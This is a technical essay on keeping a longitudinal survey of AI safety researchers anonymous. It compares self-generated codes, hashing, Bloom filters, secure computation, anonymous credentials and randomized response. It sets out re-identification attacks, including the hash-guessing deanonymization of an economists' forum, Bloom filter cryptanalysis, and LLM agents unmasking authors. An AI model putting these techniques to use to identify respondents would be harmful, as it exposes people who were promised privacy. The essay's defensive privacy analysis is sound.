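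AI safety researchers would probably make fewer careless mistakes than schoolchildren, but they may be more suspicious of a survey that asks for their mother's initial. *Developing and Validating a Novel Anonymous Method for Matching Longitudinal School-Based Data* warns that such personal questions can worry people even when the code is technically anonymous, and may affect who takes part and how well they answer. Direnga and colleagues cite a more encouraging earlier study, whose respondents rated their satisfaction with how their anonymity was protected at 4.89 on a scale from 0 to 5, but people who distrusted the code may have declined to take part.

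Adding more questions to the code can make matching worse. *Using Record Linkage to improve matching rates of subject-generated ID-codes* (Lipp, Stadtmüller and colleagues, 2021) describes a German panel with about 10,000 schoolchildren in each wave. A six-element code matched 51% of cases between the first two waves, and leaving out two of the elements raised this to 67%. Many children were unsure of their eye color or could not remember the name of their first teacher.

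### Matching codes that differ in one element

These codes succeed in large part because researchers tolerate mistakes in them. According to Direnga and colleagues, Kearney and colleagues would have linked 67% of cases in the short term and 46% in the long term if they had accepted only identical codes.

Analysts usually pair all identical codes first, then pair the remaining codes that differ in exactly one element. If M-1-07-J from the first wave has no exact match but M-0-07-J appears in the second, both codes may come from the same person, who counted a half-brother the first time but not the second. Grube, Morgan and Kearney (1989), in *Using Self-Generated Identification Codes to Match Questionnaires in Panel Studies*, used this method with students in Dublin. Over one month, it raised the share they matched from 71% to 88%, after allowing for absences.

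Grube and colleagues could not check the additional pairs directly because the questionnaires were anonymous. Instead, they compared the correlations between paired answers, which would be lower if many pairs joined answers from different people. For smoking, the correlation was 0.81 among pairs with identical codes and 0.78 among pairs whose codes had one difference. For intended drug use, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.65. The additional pairs therefore probably did not include many mismatches.

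Some teams match codes more loosely and add other checks. Lipp and colleagues scored codes by the pairs of neighboring characters they shared, and also considered year of birth, gender and number of older siblings. *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings*, a panel study of festival-goers, accepted codes that were at least 80% similar if age and gender also agreed.

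Both Grube and colleagues and Lipp and colleagues looked for each child's matching questionnaire only within the same school, which in Dublin meant searching among about 120 students. A survey of AI safety researchers lacks this advantage. Searching only within each employer would miss everyone who changed jobs between waves, so the survey team has to search the whole file.

Suppose a code has four elements with ten equally likely values each, which gives 10,000 possible codes. The expected number of pairs of people in the first wave who share a code by chance is

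(800 × 799 / 2) / 10,000 ≈ 32

About 61 people would share their code with somebody else. Direnga and colleagues' matching program never links such people, because it cannot determine which of the identical codes is the correct match. Real codes coincide more often than this, since some initials are common and most people have no more than one or two older brothers.

Allowing for one mistake makes chance matches far more common, because each code has 36 others that differ from it in one element. Suppose 46% of the 480 returning respondents, or 221 people, produce exactly the same code as before. The analysts must then compare the other 259 second-wave records with 579 first-wave records. They can expect about 540 pairs in which two different people's codes differ in one element, compared with perhaps 150 pairs in which one person made one mistake. With seven such elements, they can expect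 only about one of these chance pairs. A small field therefore needs a longer code than a school does, and the team should test every question first to check that people answer it the same way twice.

### Codes that colleagues can rebuild

A code that distinguishes respondents well enough to link their answers also helps others identify them. With 10,000 equally likely codes, 82% of the 2,000 people in the field would have a code nobody else in the field had. Sandnes recommends a similar ratio, about ten possible codes per participant, as a compromise between telling people apart and hiding them. But that advice is for codes computed from names, and it hides participants only if many people outside the survey share their codes. A field of 2,000 has too few such people for this to work.

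Colleagues also know some of the facts used in the codes, because they celebrate each other's birthdays and see middle initials on publications. Someone who knows two of the four elements can narrow the 800 respondents to about nine, and someone who knows three, to about two. Also knowing the respondent's employer would often be enough to identify them.

Direnga and colleagues recommend questions whose answers respondents know well, researchers do not know and, especially in small groups, other people cannot observe. The festival-goers' panel asked a good question of this kind, the first three letters of the first road the person lived on. Most colleagues would not know the answer, though a sibling would. Facts like this are also harder to find online than a middle name.

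The analysts may also be colleagues of the respondents, so they should not see the codes. *Reflections on the Development and Implementation of a University Student Health* describes a survey in which only the lead data custodian could see the codes that students had made. The custodian replaced them with new ones before the research team received the answers. This combines a key holder with codes respondents make, so respondents need not give their names to anyone. A custodian from outside the field is also less likely to recognize their birthdays.

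### False matches and invented changes of mind

The damage from linking errors is easiest to calculate in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk estimate. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%, and raising the log-odds by 1 moves an estimate from 10% to 23%.

Suppose estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in each wave, while the changes in individual estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the analysts mistakenly join two strangers, the apparent change is the difference between two unrelated answers. Its variance is 2² + 2² = 8, whereas the variance of real changes is 1. If the two waves have the same average and a share f of the linked pairs is false, the variance of the measured changes is

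(1 − f) × 1 + f × 8 = 1 + 7f

With 2.7% false matches, the variance is 1.189, so the standard deviation is 1.09 instead of 1. But McGloin and colleagues' 2.7% is a share of all pairs, including those they could not match. Among the pairs they did match, 3.5% were wrong, which would raise the standard deviation to 1.11.

False matches have a larger effect on the number of people who seem to have changed their minds drastically. The last column of the table counts false pairs whose apparent change exceeds 3 in log-odds, such as a jump from 10% to 69%. The count assumes that estimates and changes are normally distributed, in which case only about one of the 374 pairs would show a real change that large.

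| Share of linked pairs that are false | Standard deviation of measured changes | False pairs among 374 | False changes of more than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.7% | 1.09 | 10 | 3 |
| 3.5% | 1.11 | 13 | 4 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 37 | 11 |

A standard deviation that is 9% too high matters little for most purposes. But if the team wanted to study the researchers who changed their minds most, three of the four records it found would each combine answers from two different people.

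If the team knows roughly how many matches are false, it can correct the standard deviation, but it cannot tell which of the large changes are real. Deleting them all would also remove the people who really did change their minds, whom the team most wanted to find. The team can check by asking respondents in the second wave whether their estimate has risen, fallen or stayed about the same. Memory is unreliable, but if someone seems to have gone from 10% to 69% and reports no change, the two answers probably came from different people. If a key holder links the waves, the analysts could also ask the key holder to message the person behind a strange pair of answers.

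### People whose codes do not match

Missed matches are usually much more common than false ones. Lipp and colleagues checked for both by asking the children whether they had taken part the year before. In the second wave, 8.6% said they had taken part but had no matching code, while 0.1% had a matching code but said they had not. Between the second and third waves, the figures were 12% and 0.6%.

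In the hypothetical survey, the 106 missed matches raise the apparent number of dropouts from 320 to 426 and add 106 apparent newcomers. If the missed matches are random, the team mainly loses precision. The results are biased if wary people are less likely to match, perhaps because they skip the code questions or make up answers.

Suppose 100 of the 480 returning respondents are wary and have raised their estimates by an average of 1 in log-odds, while the average of the other 380 has not changed. The average rise across all 480 is 0.21. If the team matches 85% of the others but only 51% of the wary respondents, it still has 374 pairs, but the average rise in those pairs is 0.14, about a third less than the true rise.

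Evidence from schools suggests that the bias is usually smaller. In Dublin, 29% of unmatched students had used drugs, compared with 18% of those with identical codes. But most students could be matched, so the rate in the whole matched group (19%) was close to the rate in the full sample (22%). Some of the unmatched students had been absent for one of the surveys. Grube and colleagues report that when Kearney's team excluded absent students, very few differences remained. Researchers who fear for their jobs may behave differently from students, so those running a new panel should check for this bias in their own data.

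A simple part of the check is to ask people in the second wave whether they answered the first. The team can then compare the risk estimates of the returning respondents it matched with the estimates of those it did not. Choi's 2025 study of a sexual health program in Hong Kong schools planned a similar comparison of matched and unmatched participants. It followed 1,064 students using a five-element code of four digits and three letters.

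Missed matches accumulate in longer panels. *Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes* (Beckord, 2023) describes a 13-wave German study of crime in which the team at first compared each new wave only with the previous two. People who skipped more waves or made mistakes in their codes dropped out of the linked data. When the team later compared the unlinked questionnaires with earlier waves too, it filled 3,589 gaps.

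A key holder avoids most of these losses, because respondents do not have to remember anything. Visible codes may deter some people, but the team would probably lose fewer this way than with self-generated codes. If a code in the link put off as many people as numbered envelopes did in the health surveys, 48 of the 800 would not answer the first wave. With the same return rate of 60%, the team would still have 451 pairs, compared with 374 using self-generated codes. Visible codes would have to deter about 177 people before the two methods produced the same number of pairs. Even a smaller loss could distort the results, however, if the people who stayed away were the most worried.

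## Linking waves with cryptography

Respondents have to trust a key holder if one links their answers, and they have to rely on memory if they use self-generated codes. Cryptography can reduce both needs, although some methods still require more trust than others. Hashing is the simplest method and probably the first a survey team would think of, but it gives almost no protection in a small field.

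### Why hashing an address does not hide it

A *hash function* is a fixed procedure that turns any text into a string of characters of a set length, called the text's hash. The same text always gives the same hash. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to run the procedure backward. In an example from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the invented phone number 123-456-7890 has a 32-character hash that begins with 2813448c.

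Hashing looks well suited to a panel. The survey website could hash each respondent's email address, store the hash with the answers and delete the address. A year later the same address would give the same hash, so the team could link the two sets of answers without keeping any names.

But anyone with a list of the 2,000 people in the field can hash all their addresses and look for matches in the file, without having to reverse the hash. A single processor core would need about a millisecond for this at the speed reported in *Anonymity and Identity Online* (Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen, 2024). A deliberately slow hash function would not help much, because even at one second per hash, the whole field would take 33 minutes. Hashing a self-generated code is no better, because an attacker can try all 10,000 possible codes.

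FTC staff warn companies not to describe hashed data as anonymous, and the same warning applies to a survey team's privacy statement. According to an FTC complaint, the online counseling service BetterHelp sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would match them to people. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counseling and used this information to target advertisements.

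The best-documented failure happened on Economics Job Market Rumors, a forum where economists discuss the academic job market, mostly without logging in. The site gave each poster a new four-character username for each topic. It described this as one-way encryption, and its administrator offered a million dollars to anyone who could guess the IP address behind the administrator's own post. Ederer and colleagues almost certainly found that address.

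They guessed that the site joined the topic's number to the poster's IP address, hashed the result and displayed four characters of the hash as the username. They confirmed the guess with three posts whose addresses they already knew. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses but only 65,536 possible usernames, so roughly 65,500 addresses fit any one username, and a single post reveals little. But someone who posts in a second topic gets a second username, and on average only one wrong address would fit both by chance. After a third topic, the chance that any wrong address fits all three usernames is about 1 in 65,000.

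Ederer and colleagues did not know which posts came from the same address, so they worked out the username that every possible address would have received in each of 695,364 topics. They then looked for addresses whose usernames matched the posts from a short period far more often than chance would predict. They found 47,630 such addresses and traced about 4.7 million posts to them, or 66.1% of the forum's total. They estimate that anyone could repeat the computation for about $1,000 in rented processors.

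People share and change IP addresses, so an address does not necessarily identify one person. Ederer and colleagues named nobody. The site replaced its username scheme in May 2023, the day after they published their paper's abstract. By then an internet archive had copies of old pages with the old usernames.

The forum showed only part of each hash, which protected people who posted rarely but not those who posted often. A panel cannot rely on shortened hashes either. If the team keeps only two characters of each hash, there are 256 possible values, and about eight people in the field of 2,000 share each one, which gives them some anonymity. But about three of the 800 respondents also share each value, so the team can't reliably match each person's second answer to their first.

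### Adding a secret key

An attacker can reverse a plain hash because everybody can compute it. A keyed hash mixes in a secret:

code = H(key, address)

Here H is the hash function and the key is a random string too long to guess. Someone who steals the answers and has a list of everyone in the field still cannot compute the codes without the key, so the key has to stay secret. Some systems add a random string called a *salt* but store it next to the data, so a thief who takes both can hash the 2,000 addresses as easily as before.

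Whoever holds the key can match every code to a name within a millisecond, so respondents have to trust that person as much as they would trust someone holding a list of names and codes. The key is a single line of text, which makes it easier to guard and destroy than a list with backups, but also easier to copy unnoticed. A leak in the fourth year would expose the answers from all four waves.

Giving two organizations separate keys reduces this risk. The first computes a keyed hash of each address and passes the result to the second, which hashes it again with its own key. Neither organization alone can then link a name to a final code, although the two could do so together.

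A keyed hash also fails if the address changes. Researchers who change employers usually lose their work address, and the new one produces an unrelated code. In the earlier example, 48 of the 480 people who answered both waves had left a laboratory in between, and hashing work addresses would make all 48 look like dropouts. The team can avoid this by giving everyone on the invitation list a permanent number and hashing that instead.

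### Matching names that people misspell

Linking is harder for hospitals and statistical offices, which often want to match two databases that share no ID number, only details such as names and birthplaces. One misspelled letter changes a hash completely, so many of them use Bloom filters, which tolerate small differences.

A Bloom filter starts as a row of, say, 1,000 zeros. A program splits a name into pairs of neighboring letters, including the blank at each end, so that MEYER becomes _M, ME, EY, YE, ER and R_. It then runs each pair through perhaps 20 hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets those positions to one. MEIER shares four of its six pairs with MEYER, so their rows have many ones in the same places, while the rows of two unrelated names have few. An outside party can therefore compare the rows and find likely matches without seeing the names. *Breaking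 BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) reports that a project in Brazil used this method to link official records of about 114 million people.

The similarity that makes matching possible also helps an attacker, because common letter pairs produce common patterns of ones. Kroll and Steinmetzer (2014), in *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records*, tested such an attack on 100,000 simulated German records, each combining a first name, a surname and a city in one filter. Earlier researchers had recovered about an eighth of the names in simpler filters and suspected that combining several facts would prevent such attacks.

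Kroll and Steinmetzer's program looked for patterns that recurred across many records. It matched these to letter pairs by comparing how often they occurred, individually and together, with the frequencies of letter pairs in public lists of names and places. It recovered 59.6% of first names, 73.9% of surnames and 99.7% of cities, and all three for 44% of the records. The main step took less than seven hours on a notebook computer. The attack exploited a particular shortcut for generating the hash functions, so a more careful design would have resisted it better.

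More recent attacks compare whole databases. An attacker who has a list of names covering much the same people can measure how similar the names are to each other, do the same for the encoded records, and then match the two patterns of similarity. Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022), in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*, found that this requires a high overlap between the two databases and that success falls sharply without it. Few attackers would have such a list for a national health register, but staff pages and publications supply most of one for AI safety. It would contain nearly all 800 respondents, as well as 1,200 people who did not answer, whose presence would make the matching harder.

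One strengthened version of the Bloom filter had withstood these attacks until Armknecht and Schäfer re-identified up to 91.6% of 1,000 records encoded with it. Their attack needs many overlapping names, so they built the records from only 40 first names, 25 surnames and two cities. The rate would probably be lower for real people. They propose a replacement that resists all the attacks they tried, but cryptographers broke an earlier replacement within a year of its publication. A panel meant to run for several years should not depend on a design this new. It also has little need for such a design if the team writes its own invitation list, because the team can then give each person a unique ID number.

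### Computing with answers that nobody sees

Two organizations that have surveyed the same field may want to know how many respondents they share, or whether those people gave consistent answers. *Private set intersection* lets them find the names on both lists without showing each other the rest. In one version, each organization turns every address into a number h and raises it to a secret power, in a kind of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly undo this step. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Since

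(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

the same address ends up as the same number on both sides, whichever organization started with it. The remaining numbers reveal nothing about the people they stand for.

In a field of 2,000 people, either side can cheat by submitting everyone's name as its own list. The overlap is then the other side's entire list, so the cheat learns who answered the other survey. An outside auditor could check the lists first, or the method could reveal only the number of shared respondents. But someone who can run the count repeatedly with different lists could still work out who is included.

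*Secure multiparty computation* goes further by letting several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. It usually starts by splitting each answer into random shares. In the following example, two respondents give risk estimates of 30% and 10%, and each sends one share to each of three servers. All sums keep only their last two digits.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
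|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent's shares | 17 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Second respondent's shares | 82 | 45 | 83 | 10 |
| Total held by the server | 99 | 9 | 32 | 40 |

Each server sees only random numbers, but their three totals add up to 40, so the average estimate is 20%. A real survey would use larger numbers so that the total for 800 people fits. The servers can also multiply, though this takes extra messages between them. They could therefore link two waves, subtract each person's first estimate from the second and release only the spread of the changes.

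*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes what this involved in practice for a study in Estonia. Universities suspected that students in information technology were failing to graduate because they took jobs during their studies. Testing this meant linking education records with tax records, which Estonian law protects strictly. The education ministry and the tax board split 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records into shares before the data left their offices. A state information systems authority, the finance ministry's computing center and Cybernetica, the company that supplied the software, each ran one of the three servers.

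Preparing the data for analysis took about 385 hours of processing. For comparison, the statisticians also ran the study the conventional way, using k-anonymity with k = 3 for the education records. This removed 10% to 30% of the sample, and some estimates of how many students worked were off by 4% to 13%. The servers could use every record because no analyst saw any of them. That advantage would be larger in the invented survey because its cells are so small.

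Errors were also harder to notice and correct because the team could not see the data. A mistake in handling missing values gave most students an income of zero, and correcting it took about six days of computation. An analyst then ran the old version of the program again, which took eight more days. Another error mixed up who was still studying and who had left. The resulting charts looked plausible, so the team noticed the mistake late, and some charts were still wrong when the servers shut down on the agreed date.

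For 480 pairs of answers, processing time would hardly matter. But the analysts could not see an ambiguous entry such as 0.5, so the website would have to ask the respondent to clarify it before they left. Respondents would also have to trust the three hosts to follow the procedure and not pool their shares, as the hosts in Estonia were bound to do by contract. The servers would also need a rule against computing results for very small groups, since an average for a group of one would reveal that person's estimate.

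### A credential that respondents hold themselves

All these methods let some person or group of organizations connect names with answers, even if the organizations would have to conspire to do it. An *anonymous credential* prevents this by giving the secret needed to make that connection to the respondent. *ANONIZE* (Hohenberger, Myers and colleagues, 2014) describes a system of this kind for surveys, which has three steps.

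First, each respondent registers once. Their device picks a secret random number, the *seed*, and sends the registration office a commitment to it. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the seed from the office and prevents the respondent from changing it later. The office checks the respondent's identity and signs their name together with the commitment.

Second, a survey team chooses an identifier for its survey and publishes a signed list of the people who may answer. The team needs no further contact with them.

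Third, the respondent's device computes a one-time token:

token = F(seed, survey identifier)

F is in effect a keyed hash, except that each respondent has a different key, which nobody else knows. The device sends the token and the answers with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the survey team that the token comes from a registered seed belonging to somebody on the list, without revealing whose. A person who answers twice produces the same token twice, so the team can reject the second answer or let it replace the first. Even if the registration office and the survey team work together, they cannot tell from these messages who gave which answers.

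A dishonest team could still send someone a survey with only one name on the list. Hohenberger and colleagues therefore let respondents check that other people are eligible too. In the invented survey, each person's device could check that the list has the expected 2,000 names.

Universities have used ANONIZE for course evaluations, and the Brave browser has used it to reward people who make online content, according to *CAnonize* (Lonfils, Pereira and colleagues, 2026). Brave later switched to other methods, partly because ANONIZE needed a lot of computation and partly because Brave wanted different features. The version in *CAnonize* takes less than a tenth of a second per answer on the respondent's device, and the same on the server. At that speed, the server for the invented survey could check all 800 answers in under a minute and a half.

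ANONIZE prevents linkage across surveys by design. If a second wave has a new survey identifier, every respondent gets a new token with no visible connection to the old one. A panel would need to calculate the token from an identifier for the whole study, so that each respondent keeps the same token in every wave, and attach the wave number separately. The team would then keep both answers with the same token, whereas ANONIZE would replace one with the other. The change seems small, but a cryptographer should check it because the published security proofs cover the original design.

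A constant token protects respondents less than the original design, in which a careless comment that reveals someone's identity exposes their answers to only one survey. With a constant token, the comment exposes every answer they have given and will give in the study. The seed also becomes more sensitive, since anyone who obtains it can compute the token and find the respondent's row. An employer might obtain it by searching a work laptop, so people should register from a personal device. As with a key holder's codes, the team should replace the tokens before publishing any individual answers.

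Respondents can also lose their seeds. Someone who replaces a phone without a backup has to register again and appears in the data as a new person. If this happened to 10% of the 480 who return, the team would have 432 linked pairs, still more than the 374 it could expect from self-generated codes. The two methods would produce the same number of pairs if 22% lost their seeds. But registering before the survey takes effort, and some people who would have clicked an ordinary link will not bother. As with self-generated codes, the team has to send every reminder to all 2,000.

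### Impostors and automated answers

The proof of membership matters because a survey that anyone can take anonymously is easy to manipulate. Many people care what AI safety researchers are reported to believe, and anyone who wants to raise or lower the average needs only the link. If 40 impostors join the 800 real respondents and all answer 90%, they raise the average from 20% to 23.3%.

Impostors could do more damage to a panel. Suppose 20 of them answer both waves with consistent codes, giving 10% the first time and 90% the second. If the other 480 pairs are real and show no average change, the overall average would rise by 3.2 percentage points between waves. Like false matches, the impostors would also stand out among the largest apparent changes of mind.

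Language models make this easy. Lermen and colleagues used AI agents to identify people, which is much harder than filling in a questionnaire in the style of a worried engineer. Questions that test knowledge of the field would keep out casual outsiders but probably not a current model. Commercial survey platforms limit repeat answers through accounts, cookies or IP addresses, and Lonfils and colleagues point out that these checks tie answers to information the platform's operator controls.

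With a credential, impostors can submit only as many answers as they have registered identities. The hard part is then registration, where someone has to check that each person works in the field. For staff of AI companies, the obvious check is a message to their work address, which the employer's mail system may record. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal to survey such staff about a conditional work stoppage, lists this among its unsolved problems. Its author doubts that a work address can be verified without risk.

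Separating registration from the survey reduces what an employer could learn. If people register at a conference or through a professional association for a credential they can use in any number of surveys, the employer finds out at most that someone has one. The association could check publications or ask colleagues to vouch for newcomers instead of writing to work addresses.

No credential can show that its holder wrote the answers. A busy researcher could give the questionnaire to an AI agent, and the proof of membership would still be valid. The answers might even look unusually careful. Keeping the survey short reduces the temptation, and asking respondents whether they used AI would identify at least those who see nothing wrong with it.

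### What the messages still give away

Cryptography hides the connection between a name and a token, but a respondent's answers can still identify them, for example through a rare combination of employer and role.

Written comments are another such clue. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave a model a short piece of scientific text and five possible authors. The model typically narrowed the five to about two, and the real author was among them in 54% of cases for the most senior authors and 52% for the most junior. Picking two of five at random would succeed 40% of the time, so the model gained only a modest advantage from a short text. However, being new to the field is not much protection, since the model did almost as well with junior authors as with senior ones.

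Longer texts reveal more about their writers, mainly through their subject matter. Lermen and colleagues removed names and paper titles from the Reddit profiles of 25 academics but left research interests and institutions. Their agent identified 13 of the 25 and named the wrong person for five. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice in software engineering, whose posts were more generic, it identified nine and misidentified one. A survey team can limit this risk by storing comments in a separate file without tokens, but then it can't tell which estimate a comment explains.

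Every answer also arrives from a network address. Lonfils and colleagues say that their protocol does not hide addresses or timing, and they assume that respondents use a separate tool such as Tor to do so. Tor passes messages through several computers to hide their origin. Many respondents will not bother, and some company networks block Tor or flag its use. People are also less careful about this than one might expect. Ederer and colleagues report that about 15% of the posts on the economists' forum came from university networks.

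When someone answers can be just as revealing. If the 800 answers arrive over 20 working days of eight hours, there is one every 12 minutes on average. A colleague who notices someone filling in the survey at ten past three can look for the answer that arrived a few minutes later. Order alone can also be enough. Hohenberger and colleagues describe a system for course evaluations at the University of Virginia that revealed who had already taken part, so anyone who noted the order in which students answered could compare it with the order of the published comments.

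People also tend to do similar tasks in one sitting, which *Batching of Tasks by Users of Pseudonymous Forums (2022)* identifies as a way to connect separate pseudonyms. On a public peer review site, a reviewer who comments on two papers within a few minutes may reveal that both sets of comments come from the same person. Similarly, if a survey team puts its questions about employers in a second questionnaire with a different token, the arrival times could link the two sets of answers from anyone who completes both in one session. The website should therefore record only the wave in which each answer arrived, and the team should shuffle the answers before anyone sees them.

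### Whether respondents would trust it

Few respondents could check a system like ANONIZE for themselves. In Estonia, the finance ministry's computing center reviewed the software's complete source code before releasing any tax data. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the center judged the programming good but lacked the expertise to assess the cryptography, and accepted that other researchers had reviewed the methods. Explaining the technology to the officials and lawyers involved took several months, while survey respondents will spend perhaps a minute reading an invitation.

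Some AI safety researchers could follow the proofs, but a correct proof does not show that the website runs the program it describes. If the survey team's site supplies the software that creates the seed, a dishonest team could give some visitors a version that sends the seed back to the team. To rule this out, respondents would have to install a program that outsiders have inspected, which fewer of them will do.

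They also have reason to be skeptical of technical assurances. For years, the economists' forum told its users that one-way encryption protected them, an inaccurate claim that sounded as convincing as an accurate one would have. In the German experiments on privacy statements, a long explanation made people more suspicious, at least when the survey itself was harmless.

Most respondents will therefore probably judge the people running the survey, and will trust the cryptography if a colleague who understands it does. An independent review by a cryptographer the field knows would help more than a detailed explanation in the invitation. A stronger protocol is unlikely to change the answer of someone who trusts neither the team nor the reviewer, even if it would protect them.

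## Asking with randomized response

*Randomized response* uses chance to alter some of the answers, whereas key holders, codes and credentials hide who gave them. No single answer then proves what the respondent believes, even to a survey team that knows every respondent's name. The team can still estimate how common a belief is, because it knows the probabilities used to alter the answers.

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed the method for questions that people tend to refuse or answer falsely. Suppose a survey team wants to know how many AI safety researchers put the risk above 10%. Each respondent secretly flips two coins. If at least one lands heads, which happens 75% of the time, they answer the question "Is your estimate above 10%?" If both land tails, they answer the opposite question, "Is your estimate 10% or lower?" The team sees only a yes or a no. (Respondents should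 use their own coins, since a website that picked the question for them could also record which one it picked.)

Let π be the true share of respondents above 10%, and p the probability of answering the original question. A "yes" comes either from someone above 10% who answers that question or from someone at or below 10% who answers its opposite:

P(yes) = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The team observes the share of "yes" answers, λ, and solves for π:

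π̂ = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

With n respondents, the variance of this estimate is

Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²)

The term before the plus sign is ordinary sampling error, which a direct question has too. The term after it comes from the coins and grows without limit as p approaches one half, where the answers contain no information.

Suppose 200 people answer, about as many as work in one of the four roles in the invented survey, and the true answer for 20% of them is above 10%. With p = 0.75, the team can expect 35% to say "yes". The standard error of its estimate is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully. A typical 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 33%, instead of from 14% to 26%. To match the precision of 200 direct answers, the team would need about 1,140 randomized ones, but only 800 people answer the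 whole survey.

In return, each respondent gets a good deal of privacy. An observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague is above 10% should raise that to 43% after seeing a "yes" and lower it to 8% after a "no".

### When a direct question does better

A direct question is more precise but may be biased, so the team should compare total error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Leaving aside a small effect of the bias on the variance, randomized response has the smaller total error only if the bias of the direct question exceeds

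√(p(1 − p)/n) / (2p − 1)

For 200 people and p = 0.75, this comes to about 6 points. If the true share is 20%, the direct question is therefore better unless it would show 14% or less, which would require at least three in ten of the people above 10% to hide it. With all 800 respondents, the break-even point falls to about 3 points. That is close to the average under-reporting of 3.5 points in Blair and colleagues' collection, so the choice would still be close.

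Warner made similar comparisons for 1,000 respondents. In one of them, 60% of people belong to group A and a tenth of the others falsely say they do, which makes a direct estimate 4 percentage points too high. The mean squared error of randomized response is 3.4 times that of the direct question if people will only cooperate when p is as low as 0.6, but a fifth of it if they will cooperate when p is 0.9.

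False answers in opposite directions offset each other, which favors the direct question. When Warner assumed two groups of equal size that lied equally often, the direct question had no bias and randomized response did worse at every p. Pressures at different employers may also cancel out among AI safety researchers, but this would help only in estimating the share for the whole field.

All these comparisons assume that everybody follows the instructions and tells the truth once the coins protect them. Warner treated this assumption as an open empirical question.

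### Variants and their costs

In *forced response*, some respondents are told which answer to give instead of being asked the opposite question. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a version in which the respondent flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second flip determines whether they say "yes" or "no". The reported answer matches the true one 75% of the time, so the precision and the protection are the same as in the example above. The instructions are easier, but a quarter of respondents have to say "yes" whatever they believe, and some will refuse. If a tenth of the people told to say "yes" say "no" instead, the estimate falls from 20% to 15%.

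The *crosswise model* needs no coins. Respondents see the sensitive question next to a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February, and say only whether their answers are the same or different. About one person in six has a mother born in those months, so the model is mathematically equivalent to Warner's method with p = 1/6. This gives better precision than p = 0.75 but weaker protection, since "different" raises an observer's belief that the sensitive answer is "yes" from 20% to 56%.

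The protection disappears if the observer knows the birthday, as a sibling would. The survey team might also know it if the survey uses self-generated codes. If the team builds those codes from the respondent's month of birth and then uses the same month in a crosswise question, it can work out every respondent's answer to the sensitive question.

In *list experiments*, the method behind Blair and colleagues' figures on sensitivity bias, half the respondents report how many of, say, four harmless statements apply to them, and the other half do the same with the sensitive statement added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, the sensitive statement applies to about 20% of people. The question is easy to answer, but the estimate is very imprecise, because the number of harmless statements that apply varies from person to person and half the sample never sees the sensitive one. Respondents who report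 that all the statements on the longer list apply to them, or that none do, also reveal their answer to the sensitive one.

The result sometimes depends on which harmless statements the researchers choose, though it should not. The World Bank's Development Impact blog reports on a survey in Côte d'Ivoire that estimated the same shares with two different lists. The two estimates conflicted in five of 12 tests among women and four of 12 among men.

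The following table compares the methods for 200 respondents and a true share of 20%. It assumes full compliance and, for the list experiment, that the number of harmless statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Standard error, in points | Belief after the most incriminating answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.8 | 100% |
| Crosswise model, two birthday months | 4.9 | 56% |
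| Warner's method or forced response, p = 0.75 | 6.7 | 43% |
| List experiment, four harmless statements | about 15 | 100% if all five apply |

All four ask only whether an estimate is above 10%. A survey could instead measure the average risk estimate by having respondents add a random number to their true estimate. This number is usually Laplace noise, which is most often near zero but occasionally very large. To protect every estimate between 0% and 100% as well as the two coins do, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 129 percentage points. Someone whose true estimate is 10% might have to report 150% or −90%, and the average of 200 such reports would have a standard error of about 9 points.

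Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, collect a single yes or no instead, and a higher number makes a "yes" more likely. A person could do this by hand. They flip a coin, and if it lands heads, they draw a random number from 1 to 100 and say whether their estimate is at least that many percent. If it lands tails, they flip a second coin to choose the answer. Someone who believes 10% then says "yes" 30% of the time, and someone who believes 60% says it 55% of the time. If the average estimate is 20%, the standard error for 200 people is 6.7 points. In the paper's experiments, this method also gave smaller errors than Laplace noise.

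But these answers reveal only the average. A field in which everyone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% would give the same results as one in which a fifth are certain of it and the rest see no risk.

### What repeated answers give away

*Privacy loss*, usually written as epsilon (ε), limits how much one person's data can change what an observer infers. A method has a privacy loss of ε if, for any two beliefs and any possible answer,

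P(answer | one belief) ≤ e^ε × P(answer | the other belief)

With p = 0.75, someone whose estimate is above 10% says "yes" three times as often as someone whose estimate is below, so e^ε is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. One answer can change an observer's odds that a respondent's estimate is above 10% by at most a factor of 3. If respondents flip new coins in each wave, each answer can change the odds by up to another factor of 3, and the privacy losses add up. The table shows the case where every answer points toward an estimate above 10%.

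| Waves | Total privacy loss | Observer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 43% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 87% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 98% |

Randomizing answers with coin flips rarely hides a stable belief for long. If someone's estimate stays above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least four of their five answers will indicate this, which is enough to make an observer at least 87% confident of it. In a monthly panel, such as the one the Forecasting Research Institute runs, the possible privacy loss after a year would be 13.2.

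The same thing happens if the team asks several related questions in one wave. Warner suggested estimating a distribution over five classes by asking separately about each class. Changing a person's class changes the true answers to two of the five questions, so the loss is 2.2 in a single wave.

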